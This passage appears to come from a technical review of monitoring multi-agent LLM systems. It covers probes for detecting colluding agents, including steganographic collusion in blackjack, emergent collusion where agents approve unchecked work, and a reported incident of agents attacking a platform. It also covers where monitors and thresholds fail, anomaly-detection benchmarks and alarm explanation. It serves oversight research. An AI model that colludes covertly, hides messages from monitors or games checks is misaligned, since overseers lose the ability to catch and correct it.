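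The other three methods are not derived this way. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the mean, variance and range of the scores together with Deception Split. Sorted Concatenation sorts the agents by score, joins their full lists of activations and trains a classifier on a compressed version of the result. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures the average cosine similarity between the agents' activations.

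### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to find out whether these methods work outside the situations used for training. Each run has four agents. In collusion runs, two of them receive secret instructions and a private channel, and in control runs, all four are honest. The benchmark has three parts:

- **CORE** has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields, such as medicine, finance and law. Each decision has one collusion run and one control run. After removing runs in which the agents did not collude as instructed, the researchers had 36 collusion runs for training.
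- **TRANSFER** has six kinds of task with a different structure, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. It contains 36 collusion runs and 36 control runs before checks for failed collusion.
- **STEGO** has 20 blackjack sessions, again with and without collusion. Two players secretly pass information through ordinary-looking conversation.

For each of four open-weight models, the researchers trained one probe on CORE alone and applied it to the other two parts without further training. Each cell shows the AUROC on TRANSFER, then on STEGO.

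| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
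| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

In the paper's headline result, the best method for each model reaches an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on STEGO. TRANSFER is harder, and results vary by task as well as by model. On the research-report task with GPT-OSS-20B, Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest runs higher than collusive ones. For three of the six TRANSFER tasks, GPT-OSS-20B produced no usable collusion runs because the agents refused or the runs failed the researchers' checks.

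### Choosing a method before seeing the results

An operator has to choose a method before collusion occurs, so the best of five results overstates the performance they can expect. No method reaches 0.99 on STEGO for all four models. Sorted Concatenation has the highest average, at 0.94, but scores only 0.77 with GPT-OSS-20B. An operator who picked Deception Split for that model would get 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

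CORE is little help in choosing a method, because every method scores between 0.91 and 1.00 there. TRANSFER is more useful, because for each of the four models, the method with the highest AUROC on TRANSFER also scores 0.99 or 1.00 on STEGO. This suggests that an operator could choose a method using one set of unfamiliar tasks and then use it on another. But the pattern was found in existing results from four models, and for GPT-OSS-20B the choice would have rested on three small groups of runs. A proper test would fix the rule for choosing a method first and then apply it to new models.

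A high AUROC also does not guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate. With Llama-3.1-70B and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method on TRANSFER caught only 38% of collusion runs, while Activation Alignment caught all of them on STEGO. These figures are uncertain because TRANSFER has only 36 control runs and STEGO has only 20. Even if no control run exceeds a threshold, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 8% on TRANSFER and 14% on STEGO.

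Larger groups make structural collusion, the kind in TRANSFER, harder to detect. When Rose and colleagues used eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best method's AUROC on TRANSFER was 0.64, compared with 0.88 for four agents. AUROC on STEGO stayed close to 1.00.

### Comparison with language-model monitors

Rose and colleagues also asked language models to read the public conversation in STEGO and flag suspicious sessions.

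| Monitor | What it received besides the conversation | Collusion runs flagged, out of 20 | Control runs flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and blackjack examples | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from CORE | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
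| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and blackjack examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from CORE | 11 | 0 |

The transcripts do contain evidence of the collusion, because Claude separated the two groups perfectly after it had seen examples of similar cases. Without examples, it either missed almost half of the collusion runs or raised many false alarms. Examples from CORE give the fairest comparison with the probes, which were also limited to that data.

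The probes still had an advantage because they used activations from colluders that had just processed a secret instruction, while the language-model monitors were given only the public conversation. An operator who can record activations can usually also read the agents' instructions, which in NARCBench would reveal the plan without any probe. The benchmark is therefore most useful as a stand-in for collusion that leaves no written instruction.

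### Collusion that nobody instructed

Emergent collusion arises without an instruction to collude. Rose and colleagues studied it in an existing experiment in which two agents checked each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limited message length, so neither agent could send enough for a proper check, but in 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent approved the work anyway.

The researchers applied the Qwen probes from CORE to these rounds:

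| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

All three methods that rely only on probe scores performed at chance. A direction that separates instructed colluders from honest agents apparently does little to identify agents that approve work they could not check. Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment, which use the full activations, partly transferred to this case.

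Claude Sonnet 5 found that agents openly said they were coordinating in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes. A monitor that looks for an admission would therefore miss nearly all of them. A monitor could also compare each approval with the information the agent had received, but this count does not measure how well that would work.

It is also unclear how many of the 229 episodes were collusion. Rose and colleagues say that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement. Their count includes rounds with only one offending agent, although their definition of collusion requires at least two.

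A second experiment imitated part of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform. Agents could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs, only four agents did so. The researchers applied a probe for Qwen3-32B to a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, after cutting the lists of activations to the same length. The best AUROC was 0.74. This is very weak evidence, because there were so few positive cases and a given position in the lists may not have the same meaning in both models.

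### Access to the model

Probes require access to the activations of every agent in the group. Companies that run open-weight models themselves have this access, as do AI developers with their own models. Outside evaluators may get it for tests before release. Customers who use a model over the internet must rely on the provider to run the probe.

Access to activations is harder to arrange when agents come from several providers. Each provider could score its own agents, but someone would have to combine the scores, and scores alone are not enough for Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment, which need the full activations. Each model also needs its own probe, so scores from different models may not be comparable. Rose and colleagues used the same model for all the agents in each NARCBench run, so they did not test mixed groups.

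### A fixed threshold in new conditions

A change in the agents' circumstances can make a threshold unsuitable even if the probe still ranks cases well. Suppose that honest and collusion runs have normally distributed scores with means of 0 and 3, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 75% of collusion runs. If a new type of task lowers all scores by 1.5, the AUROC stays at 0.98 but the monitor catches only 20% of them. If the task raises all scores by 1.5 instead, the false-positive rate rises to 20%.

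Rose and colleagues mention later work in which colluding agents knew about the monitoring. The probes' ranking mostly held up, but recall at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. In a smaller test of their own, Rose and colleagues told Qwen agents that they were being evaluated. Average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for Deception Split and from 0.86 to 0.83 for Peak Suspicion, but rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for Activation Alignment. They did not report recall at a fixed threshold for this test.

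Deception Split can cope with a change that affects all agents equally, because the change cancels when the monitor subtracts one mean from the other, but it cannot correct for a change that affects only the colluders. The operator needs normal runs from the new conditions to reset the threshold for the other methods, and these runs will not show whether recall has fallen.

### What is missing for step-by-step use

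Rose and colleagues describe a sequential test for live monitoring but leave its implementation and testing to future work. The monitor would convert each step's p-value into the return on a bet, multiply the returns and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20, as in the earlier betting example. With the conversion they prefer, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by about 4.5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.64. Three steps in a row at 0.01 would trigger an alarm at the start of a run. After ten steps at 0.5, it would take six, so the test, like the single gambler, is slower to detect late changes.

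As printed, however, the procedure applies the conversion directly to the five statistics, which are not p-values, so a more suspicious value would count as weaker evidence. The operator would first have to use normal runs to turn each statistic into a conformal p-value. The p-values must also remain valid given all earlier steps. This is hard to ensure because the earlier conversation stays in an agent's context and can keep its score high for many steps.

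The results also do not show how quickly the probes would detect collusion. For TRANSFER and STEGO, the researchers used activations only from the final round, so it is unknown whether the probes would have raised an alarm before the colluders acted.

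## How well do detectors perform on the same data?

Most of the results in the previous sections come from developers who tested their own detectors on their own data. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues published MAADBench, a benchmark on which they compared 25 detectors. They built the benchmark from tasks with known answers, so a program can label every action as right or wrong.

### An escape room with known answers

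The agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room. Each puzzle has a clue, which is a maths or programming problem, and a measuring instrument. The agents find the real clue and the real instrument among fakes, solve the problem, convert the answer to the instrument's unit and add it to the reading.

In one example, the clue contains two short programs. The first returns 3, and the second uses it to return 16. The rules add 1,000,000 to the result of every programming clue, which gives 1,000,016 kelvin. A thermometer in the room reads 88 °C, so the correct final reading is 1,000,104 °C. Another thermometer is fake because it reads −218 °C in a comfortable room, and another clue is fake because its program has mismatched brackets.

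An observer, a clue solver, an item manager and a planner share the work, which consists of seven kinds of action: choosing a puzzle, picking the clue, solving it, picking the instrument, calling a conversion tool, computing the final reading and checking whether the puzzle is solved. The labelling program compares the output of each action with the correct answer, so labelling takes almost no effort.

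Easy rooms have one puzzle and extreme rooms have four. In an extreme room, solving one puzzle can lock or unlock the instruments for the others, so the wrong order can make the room unsolvable.

Ma and colleagues ran five models on 200 rooms, with and without conversion tools. They ran GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Claude Opus 4.8 has no temperature setting. The runs produced 5,200 traces and cost about $394 in model fees. Opus 4.8 solved 48% of its rooms and GPT-4.1 solved 17%. Developers can generate new rooms and traces the same way when new models come out.

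The detectors were compared on the runs at temperature zero, which contain 17,180 actions. Of these, 19.68% are anomalous, meaning the agent got the action wrong.

### Results by level of supervision

Most of the detectors received either token counts, latency and an embedding of everything the agents had written so far, or a graph of the run. The Gemma detectors, open-weight language models from Google, read the trace itself. The next table shows selected results. The last column averages the AUROCs calculated separately for each of the seven kinds of action.

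| Labels used | Detector | AUROC, all actions | AUROC, average by kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Isolation Forest | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| None | Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Normal actions only | BlindGuard | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 5% of anomalies | DeepSAD | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5% of anomalies | G-Safeguard | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Six examples in the prompt | Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.71 |
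| All | G-Safeguard | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| All | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| All | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.78 |

XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. DeepSAD trains a neural network to place normal actions near a central point and known anomalies far from it. DOMINANT is an autoencoder for graphs.

Detectors perform much better with labels. Without them, the four Gemma models scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and no other unlabelled method did better. One likely reason is that errors are common in MAADBench. About 43% of final readings are wrong, so errors are hard to detect by looking for unusual actions.

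BlindGuard ranked normal actions as more suspicious than anomalous ones. It flags the agent least like the others, a rule that does not suit MAADBench, where agents have different jobs.

The first column of scores partly reflects how often each kind of action fails. Agents get 43% of final readings wrong but only 0.5% of the checks on whether a puzzle is solved. If the five actions that every puzzle requires were equally common, a rule that scored each action only by its kind would have an AUROC of about 0.82, nearly as high as G-Safeguard's with full labels.

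The last column shows scores without this advantage. DOMINANT's score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, so it does no better than chance at telling a wrong final reading from a right one. Gemma 4 31B's score rises from 0.63 to 0.71 when its prompt contains three normal and three anomalous examples, matching the fully supervised G-Safeguard. These averages are imprecise because some kinds of action have very few errors.

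*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar problem in 660 customer-service runs by a single agent. The number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for a detector based on text embeddings and 0.79 for one based on activations. The text detector scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.55 when another model did. The paper therefore recommends reporting how much a detector improves on the best rule that ignores the content of the run.

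### Planning errors and changes of model

Detectors had their lowest average AUROC, 0.51, on the action of choosing the next puzzle. In one extreme room, the compass puzzle is the only safe place to start. Starting with the scale leads to a dead end, but it looks harmless because it unlocks the thermometer and locks nothing. This kind of error has no visible effect when the planner makes it.

Scores differed widely between detectors. Without examples, the Gemma models scored between 0.19 and 0.36, so they usually rated bad choices as less suspicious than good ones. XGBoost scored 0.87, but this does not show that it can judge a plan, because it may have relied on identifying which model made each choice. Its inputs include token counts and latency, which can help identify a model, and some models chose badly much more often than others. In the full dataset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 chose badly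 29% and 34% of the time, while the other three models did so at most 5% of the time. If all five models made equally many choices, a detector that only identified the model would score about 0.81.

Detection was generally easiest on DeepSeek-R1's traces and hardest on those of the GPT models, probably partly because of formatting. In the full dataset, more than half of DeepSeek-R1's attempts to pick a clue failed, always because of formatting errors such as invalid JSON, which an ordinary parser can catch.

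The AUROC of Gemma 4 31B with examples varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model had produced the traces. Detectors trained on more labels varied less, but their training data included traces from all five models. The results therefore do not show how well these detectors would work after an operator switches to a sixth model.

### Silent and loud errors

Ma and colleagues call a wrong action silent if the agents still solve the puzzle and loud if they do not. Between 7.7% and 30.4% of errors were silent, depending on the model. Wrong final readings were always loud, while bad planning choices were always silent by this definition because they affect later puzzles rather than the current one.

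Loud errors do more damage, but they were often harder to detect without labelled anomalies. A wrong final reading is still a plausible number in the right format, and the detector has no correct answer to compare it with. Detectors trained on full labels did better on loud errors, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. This comparison leaves out silent formatting errors, which are easy to catch.

Other researchers use "silent" differently. Naagarajan and Streif use it for a run that misses its goal without producing an error message, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses it for a failed run whose last step is correct. Under both definitions the task fails, but an error in MAADBench is silent only when the puzzle is solved. Results for "silent failures" are therefore not comparable across these papers.

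### The first error in a chain

An early error often causes later ones. If the observer picks a fake clue, the solver may answer the wrong problem and the item manager may then compute a wrong reading. MAADBench labels all three actions as anomalous, even if the item manager's arithmetic is correct. An alarm on the last action would count as correct but would point to the item manager instead of the observer, which made the original error.

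Ma and colleagues measured recall separately for the first, middle and last errors in a chain:

| Detector | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 25 | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| DOMINANT | 53% | 40% | 2% |
| DevNet, trained with 5% of anomalies | 17% | 32% | 77% |
| XGBoost | 38% | 65% | 67% |

Suppose a chain contains three errors, and XGBoost's chance of catching each one does not depend on whether it caught the others. It would raise its first alarm at the first error in 38% of chains, at the second in 40% and at the third in 15%. It would miss all three errors in the remaining 7%. In more than half of chains, the first alarm would come after the original error had spread.

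Most of this pattern comes from the kinds of action at each position. Recall on first errors was at most four percentage points lower than recall on the same kinds of action across the whole dataset. For supervised detectors, recall on middle errors was 12 points higher, probably because more of the preceding text was wrong.

### What the scores mean for live monitoring

XGBoost's published F1 score and balanced accuracy imply a recall of about 59% and a false-positive rate of about 9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal actions that raise no alarm. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 actions to estimate how many alarms an operator would have to handle.

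| Share of actions that are anomalous | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.68%, as in MAADBench | 1,161 | 723 | 62% |
| 1% | 59 | 891 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 899 | 0.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is anomalous and recall stays the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06% for half the alarms to be true. The test set is too small to measure a rate that low reliably, because its roughly 2,760 normal actions would produce fewer than two false alarms.

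Even the 9% rate depends on information an operator would not have, because Ma and colleagues set each threshold using the known number of anomalies in the test set. Detectors with the same AUROC can also perform differently at a given threshold. With labels for 5% of anomalies, DeepSAD and G-Safeguard both have an AUROC of 0.80, but DeepSAD has an F1 score of 0.49 and G-Safeguard 0.32.

The split into training and test data probably makes the supervised detectors look better than they are. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of actions to training and 20% to testing, without keeping actions from the same run together. For a test action from a run of nine, the chance that none of the other eight actions are in the training data is 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million.

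This overlap matters because each action's embedding covers everything the agents have written so far. Neighbouring actions therefore have embeddings based on much of the same text, and they often share an error. A supervised detector could recognise the run instead of the error. Splitting by run would not fully solve the problem, because all five models worked on the same 200 rooms. Stricter tests would hold out whole rooms or a whole model. Ma and colleagues report neither, so the size of the effect is unknown.

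The Gemma detectors had a different advantage because they received complete traces. They could use later events to assess an early action, which a live monitor cannot do. XGBoost used only text up to the current action, but its training and test data still overlapped.

AUROC also doesn't measure delay. In the toner run with last month's price, an alarm could prevent the order only if it came before the executor placed it, but AUROC would be the same if the alarm came just afterwards.

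MAADBench contains no attackers, and its labels mark mistakes on a task, so a high score does not show that a detector can recognise malice. The benchmark also doesn't test how detectors treat behaviour that is new but harmless. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard were designed to defend against attacks, and their results on MAADBench do not contradict their results on attacks.

### MAST, TRAIL and Silent Failures

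Three earlier datasets also contain labelled agent traces, but their developers built them for different purposes.

| Dataset | Labels | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 14 failure modes for each trace, mostly from a language model | 1,642 traces | Explaining why multi-agent systems fail |
| TRAIL | Type, location and impact of each error, from people | 148 traces, 841 errors | Testing language models as debuggers |
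| Silent Failures | Normal or anomalous for each trace, from a script and expected paths | 4,275 and 894 traces, as reported | Comparing anomaly detectors |

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a taxonomy of failure modes, by closely reading 150 traces. The modes include repeating a step, losing context and ignoring another agent's input. OpenAI's o1 then labelled the full collection. Its labels matched those of human experts 94% of the time, but most modes are absent from most traces, so always answering "absent" would be right about 84% of the time.

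Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The model's kappa was 0.77, and it missed 23% of the failure modes that the experts had marked. Such mistakes affect the scores of detectors tested against these labels. The labels also apply to whole traces, so they cannot be used to measure detection delay. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language-model judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical inputs.

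In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people link every error in a set of traces to the span where it occurred. The traces came from a multi-agent system that answered research questions and a single agent that fixed software bugs. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the type and location of errors with a joint accuracy of 18% on the research questions and 5% on the bugs. The models tested date from early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

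TRAIL is better suited to locating errors than to measuring false alarms, because 144 of its 148 traces contain at least one error. The researchers also gave the software agent extra restrictions to provoke errors, so the mix of errors may differ from that in ordinary use.

**Silent Failures.** Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant for *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They labelled a trace anomalous if it departed from an expert's expected path, contained a recorded error, or called any agent or tool more than once. XGBoost classified 98% of the stock-market traces and 95% of the research traces correctly. A detector trained only on normal traces classified 96% and 90% correctly.

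These figures are hard to interpret because the detectors' inputs overlap with the labelling rules. The inputs include the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps, which differ whenever a step is repeated. A detector can therefore score well by relearning the rule against repeated calls.

The rule is also too strict for many systems. In the harmless toner run, the planner calls the executor twice, so the run would count as anomalous. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones with Gemini 3 Flash, so repetition alone is a poor sign of failure.

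The trace counts for the stock-market data also contain an error. Pathak and colleagues report 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces, which add up to 4,725 rather than 4,275. More than 60% of the traces in both datasets are anomalous, a much higher share than in MAADBench. According to Ma and colleagues, neither dataset is public, so other researchers cannot check the counts or try a different labelling rule.

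### Measures for a real-time benchmark

A real-time benchmark should show a detector the run one step at a time and record when it raises an alarm. *ASCon* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of test. The detector receives the task and the run so far, and has to name the earliest faulty step. The prompt includes an instruction not to report a failure merely because the task is unfinished.

AUROC could remain as a measure of ranking, but the benchmark would also need:

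- **Delay.** The time from the first error to the first alarm, in steps and in seconds, including the time needed to collect and process the inputs. It should report missed errors alongside the delay, so that a detector does not look fast because it catches only easy cases.
- **Prevention.** The share of harmful actions for which the alarm comes early enough to stop them.
- **False alarms over time.** The number per agent-hour and the average run length, measured on long streams of normal work.
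- **Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget.** The developer should set the threshold on separate runs, without knowing how many anomalies the test contains.
- **Precision at realistic anomaly rates.** The benchmark should state these rates and use several of them, because the true rate in deployment is often unknown.

Measuring a detector's delay requires agreement on where the first error is. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two annotators independently marked the first error in each run, and their agreement on its location had a kappa of 0.73. MAADBench's known answers avoid most of this uncertainty, but only for tasks that have them.

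To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises at most one false alarm per 100,000 normal actions, a developer would need about 300,000 independent normal actions with no false alarms. Generating them would cost less than $4,000 at MAADBench's average of about one cent per model call. Actions within a run are not independent, so the developer would actually need more than 300,000.

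## How can an alarm be explained to the person who must act on it?

An overseer who receives only an anomaly score has to search the trace for what to check. An explanation can shorten the search, but it can also send the overseer to the wrong agent. This section covers how to produce explanations and test whether they are correct, and the next covers whether they improve people's decisions.

### Five questions about one alarm

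Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at step 7 of the toner run that used last month's price, just before the executor places the order. The overseer may want to know five things.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What departed from normal? | The planner ordered a purchase although the researcher had found no price. |
| Which agent and step did it come from? | The planner's message at step 7, the first record that contains the price of €184. |
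| Why did the detector respond? | Its score reached 6.5, above the threshold of 6, mostly because step 7 contradicts step 6. |
| What caused the behaviour? | The planner took last month's price from memory. |
| What would have cleared the alarm? | A price from a supplier's page, or an order form that had not timed out at step 5. |

The last answer shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. The time-out helped raise the score above the threshold but did not affect the planner's choice of price.

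A good explanation of this alarm could read: "The planner told the executor to order at €184 (step 7), but the researcher had just reported that no supplier lists a price (step 6). No earlier record in this run contains €184. The price may have come from memory, but this is unconfirmed. A time-out at step 5 also raised the score. Hold the order and check the price."

A misleading explanation could read: "The executor had trouble with the order form (step 5) and is about to spend €184, close to the €200 limit. It may be retrying without checking the price. Restart the executor." The time-out, the amount and the limit are real. But the detector does not use the limit, the executor is following instructions, and a restart would leave the planner's instruction in place.

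### Splitting a score into contributions

CUSUM's score is the sum of the evidence from every step since its last reset to zero. If the monitor treats its inputs as independent, each step's evidence is the sum of the evidence from each input. In an invented example, the inputs are the error flag, the latency and a measure of how badly a message fits the ones before it, and the score is zero after step 4.

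| Step | Agent | Error | Latency | Text | Step total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | executor | +1.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | researcher | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 | planner | −0.2 | −0.1 | +4.6 | +4.3 | 6.5 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 6.5 | |

The columns give the contributions by feature, with 78% from the text. The rows give them by time and agent: 4.3 from the planner, 2.0 from the executor and 0.2 from the researcher. CUSUM estimates that the change began at the first step after the last reset. Here that is step 5, two steps too early because of the time-out.

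When an anomaly lies in a combination of events, there is more than one exact way to split its score between them. In the 1,000 earlier runs, the researcher found no price in 10% and the executor placed an order in 88%, but the two never occurred together. Suppose the monitor gives the combination a probability p of 1 in 1,000 and scores it as −ln p, or 6.9. Counting the missing price first assigns 2.3 points to the missing price and leaves 4.6 for the order. Counting the order first assigns 0.1 to the order and leaves 6.8 for the missing price.

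The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each factor's contribution over all the sequences in which the factors could be added. It assigns 4.5 points to the missing price and 2.4 to the order. The researcher, whose report was correct, therefore receives about two-thirds of the anomaly score, which shows that contributions do not measure blame.

Contributions are also noisy when many agents change slightly. In the earlier example, the scores of 100 out of 1,000 agents rose by 1, and the sum of all scores raised the alarm. About 36 agents would then score above 2, but only about 16 of them would be among the 100 that changed. The overseer can therefore trust that something has shifted, but can't rely on a list of high-scoring agents to show which ones changed.

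### Highlighting words with XG-Guard

A contribution of 4.6 from "text" does not show which words matter. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which scores each agent's whole response and every token in it.

XG-Guard embeds the response and its tokens, and a graph neural network adds information from neighbouring agents. It then averages the results over all agents to get a "theme" for the conversation. An agent's sentence-level score is the distance of its response from the theme, and its token-level score is the average distance of its tokens from a second, token-level theme. After standardising both sets of scores, XG-Guard combines them:

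final score = sentence score + c × token score,

where c is the covariance between the two sets. For example, if three agents have sentence scores of 1.4, −0.7 and −0.7 and token scores of 1.0, 0.4 and −1.4, then c is 0.7 and the first agent's final score is 2.1. If all the token scores had the opposite sign, c would be −0.7 and the final scores would be the same. Pan and colleagues designed it this way because a few malicious words can pull the token-level theme towards themselves, so that the honest agents look like outliers.

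Training uses only normal conversations. The model learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and to separate the agent from the theme of another conversation chosen at random.

Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on six sets of attacks and four group structures. Its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1.00, compared with 0.56 to 0.94 for BlindGuard and 0.95 to 1.00 for G-Safeguard. They write that XG-Guard exceeds 0.90 in every setting, but two of their 24 values are slightly below that. The tests always treated the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, so they do not show how often XG-Guard would isolate agents in a group with no attackers.

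Detection depends heavily on how the scores from the two levels are combined. For tool attacks in tree-shaped groups, AUROC was 0.996 with the covariance, 0.91 with sentence scores alone and 0.48 with a simple average of the two levels.

To explain an alarm, XG-Guard multiplies each token's distance from the theme by c and highlights the tokens with the highest results. These results come from the calculation that produces the score, which is an advantage over a description written afterwards. However, they cover only the token-level part of the score, and the sentence-level part has no such breakdown. When c is negative, XG-Guard instead highlights the tokens closest to the theme.

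The evidence for XG-Guard's explanations is a set of example texts with highlighted words. XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "find the personal details", but sometimes also punctuation marks, because a comma's embedding carries information from the words around it. Pan and colleagues did not measure whether removing the highlighted words would lower the score.

Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard can flag an agent merely because its job differs from the others'. In the toner run, it might highlight the researcher's report of the missing price, which is the one correct warning. The explanation would accurately show what the detector reacted to but still point to the wrong agent.

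### Detection rules that people can read

Another approach is to build the detector from rules that an engineer can read. *Argos* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write these rules as short Python programs for cloud metrics like processor use and network traffic. In one incident it describes, a network fault left 256 graphics processors waiting at full load for half an hour before people stopped the job. Existing monitors missed the fault because high use looks healthy. Engineers could afterwards add a rule such as "all processors at 100% for more than 15 minutes", but writing rules by hand for every metric takes too much work.

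Argos uses three language-model agents in a loop:

1. The detection agent reads labelled data, describes normal and abnormal behaviour in comments, and writes code to match.
2. The repair agent runs the code on dummy data and corrects any errors that stop it from running.
3. The review agent compares the rule's accuracy with that of the previous version. If accuracy has dropped, it receives the changes and the cases that the new version gets wrong, and revises the rule.

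One resulting rule raises an alarm when a value differs from the recent average by more than 20%, or when the recent average differs from a longer-term average by more than 20%. The language model isn't used during live detection, so the same data always produce the same alarm. By contrast, when Gu and colleagues had a language model look for anomalies in the same metric ten times, it gave a different result each time.

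The loop is necessary because first attempts averaged an F1 score of only 0.13 on one public dataset. The finished system combines the rules with an existing detector. Its F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.81 on two public datasets and 0.93 on Microsoft's internal data, compared with 0.82, 0.77 and 0.72 for the best alternatives. These scores are the best of five training attempts. A later summary of the project by Gu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adds a third public dataset, on which *Argos* scored only 0.55.

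The combined system is only partly readable, because alarms from the existing detector, usually a neural network, come without a rule. The rules alone scored 0.89, 0.80 and 0.94, so an operator could use only the rules and have an explanation for every alarm with almost no loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues did not test whether engineers understand the rules or find faults faster with them.

Argos needs numbers at regular intervals, but agents produce text at irregular intervals. A comparable rule for the toner system would be "raise an alarm if an order uses a price that appears on no page opened in this run". Another program would first have to extract the prices, and its mistakes could cause false or missed alarms. The overseer would also learn only what the planner did, not why.

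### Replaying a run with one step changed

To find out what caused the order, the overseer can rerun the system from step 7 with a different message from the planner, such as "No price found, ask the manager". If the executor no longer places the order, the planner's original message helped cause it. The first section defined a step as anomalous if correcting it turns failure into success, and this rerun applies a similar test to a live system.

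Because agents behave partly at random, one replay proves little. If the executor places the order in nine of ten replays with the original message and in none of ten with the changed one, the message is very likely the cause. If it places the order five times with the original and three times with the changed one, the difference could easily be chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes a similar comparison in reverse, by putting one wrong argument into a tool call and comparing the result with a clean run of the same task.

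A replay must use a simulated purchasing system, because otherwise it would order more toner. The agents' memory and the suppliers' pages must be as they were at step 7. Repeating steps 7 and 8 takes about three seconds, so the system would have to hold the real order until the result is ready.

A replay shows which steps can change the outcome, but there are usually several. A price in the researcher's report would have made the order legitimate, and the executor could have stopped it by asking for the source. Choosing among these steps requires a rule about responsibility. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have saved the run, which in the toner case is the planner's message. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns blame to an agent that was supposed to catch the mistake and did not. If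 the toner system had an auditor that had to approve prices, the blame would fall on the auditor under this second rule.

Developers can also use a replay to test a proposed repair. *AgentCheck* (2026) lets them reproduce a fault in their own agent, apply a fix and check whether the failure disappears. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests whether an explanation holds more widely by giving the same agent new tasks in which the supposed cause is still present. For the planner, that could mean asking it for paper or ink when no supplier lists a price. If it again uses an old price, the explanation has correctly predicted its behavior on a new task.

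### How accurately can failures be traced?

Failure attribution means naming the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. The standard benchmark is Who&When (2025), which has 184 failed runs with labels for both. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because an agent usually takes several steps and choosing any of them still identifies the right agent.

Deng and colleagues reran the benchmark's original prompts on 2026 models. Models given the whole trace at once named the right agent in about 62% of runs but the exact step in only 15% to 18%. With a prompt that repeatedly halves the trace, they found the step in up to 37.5%.

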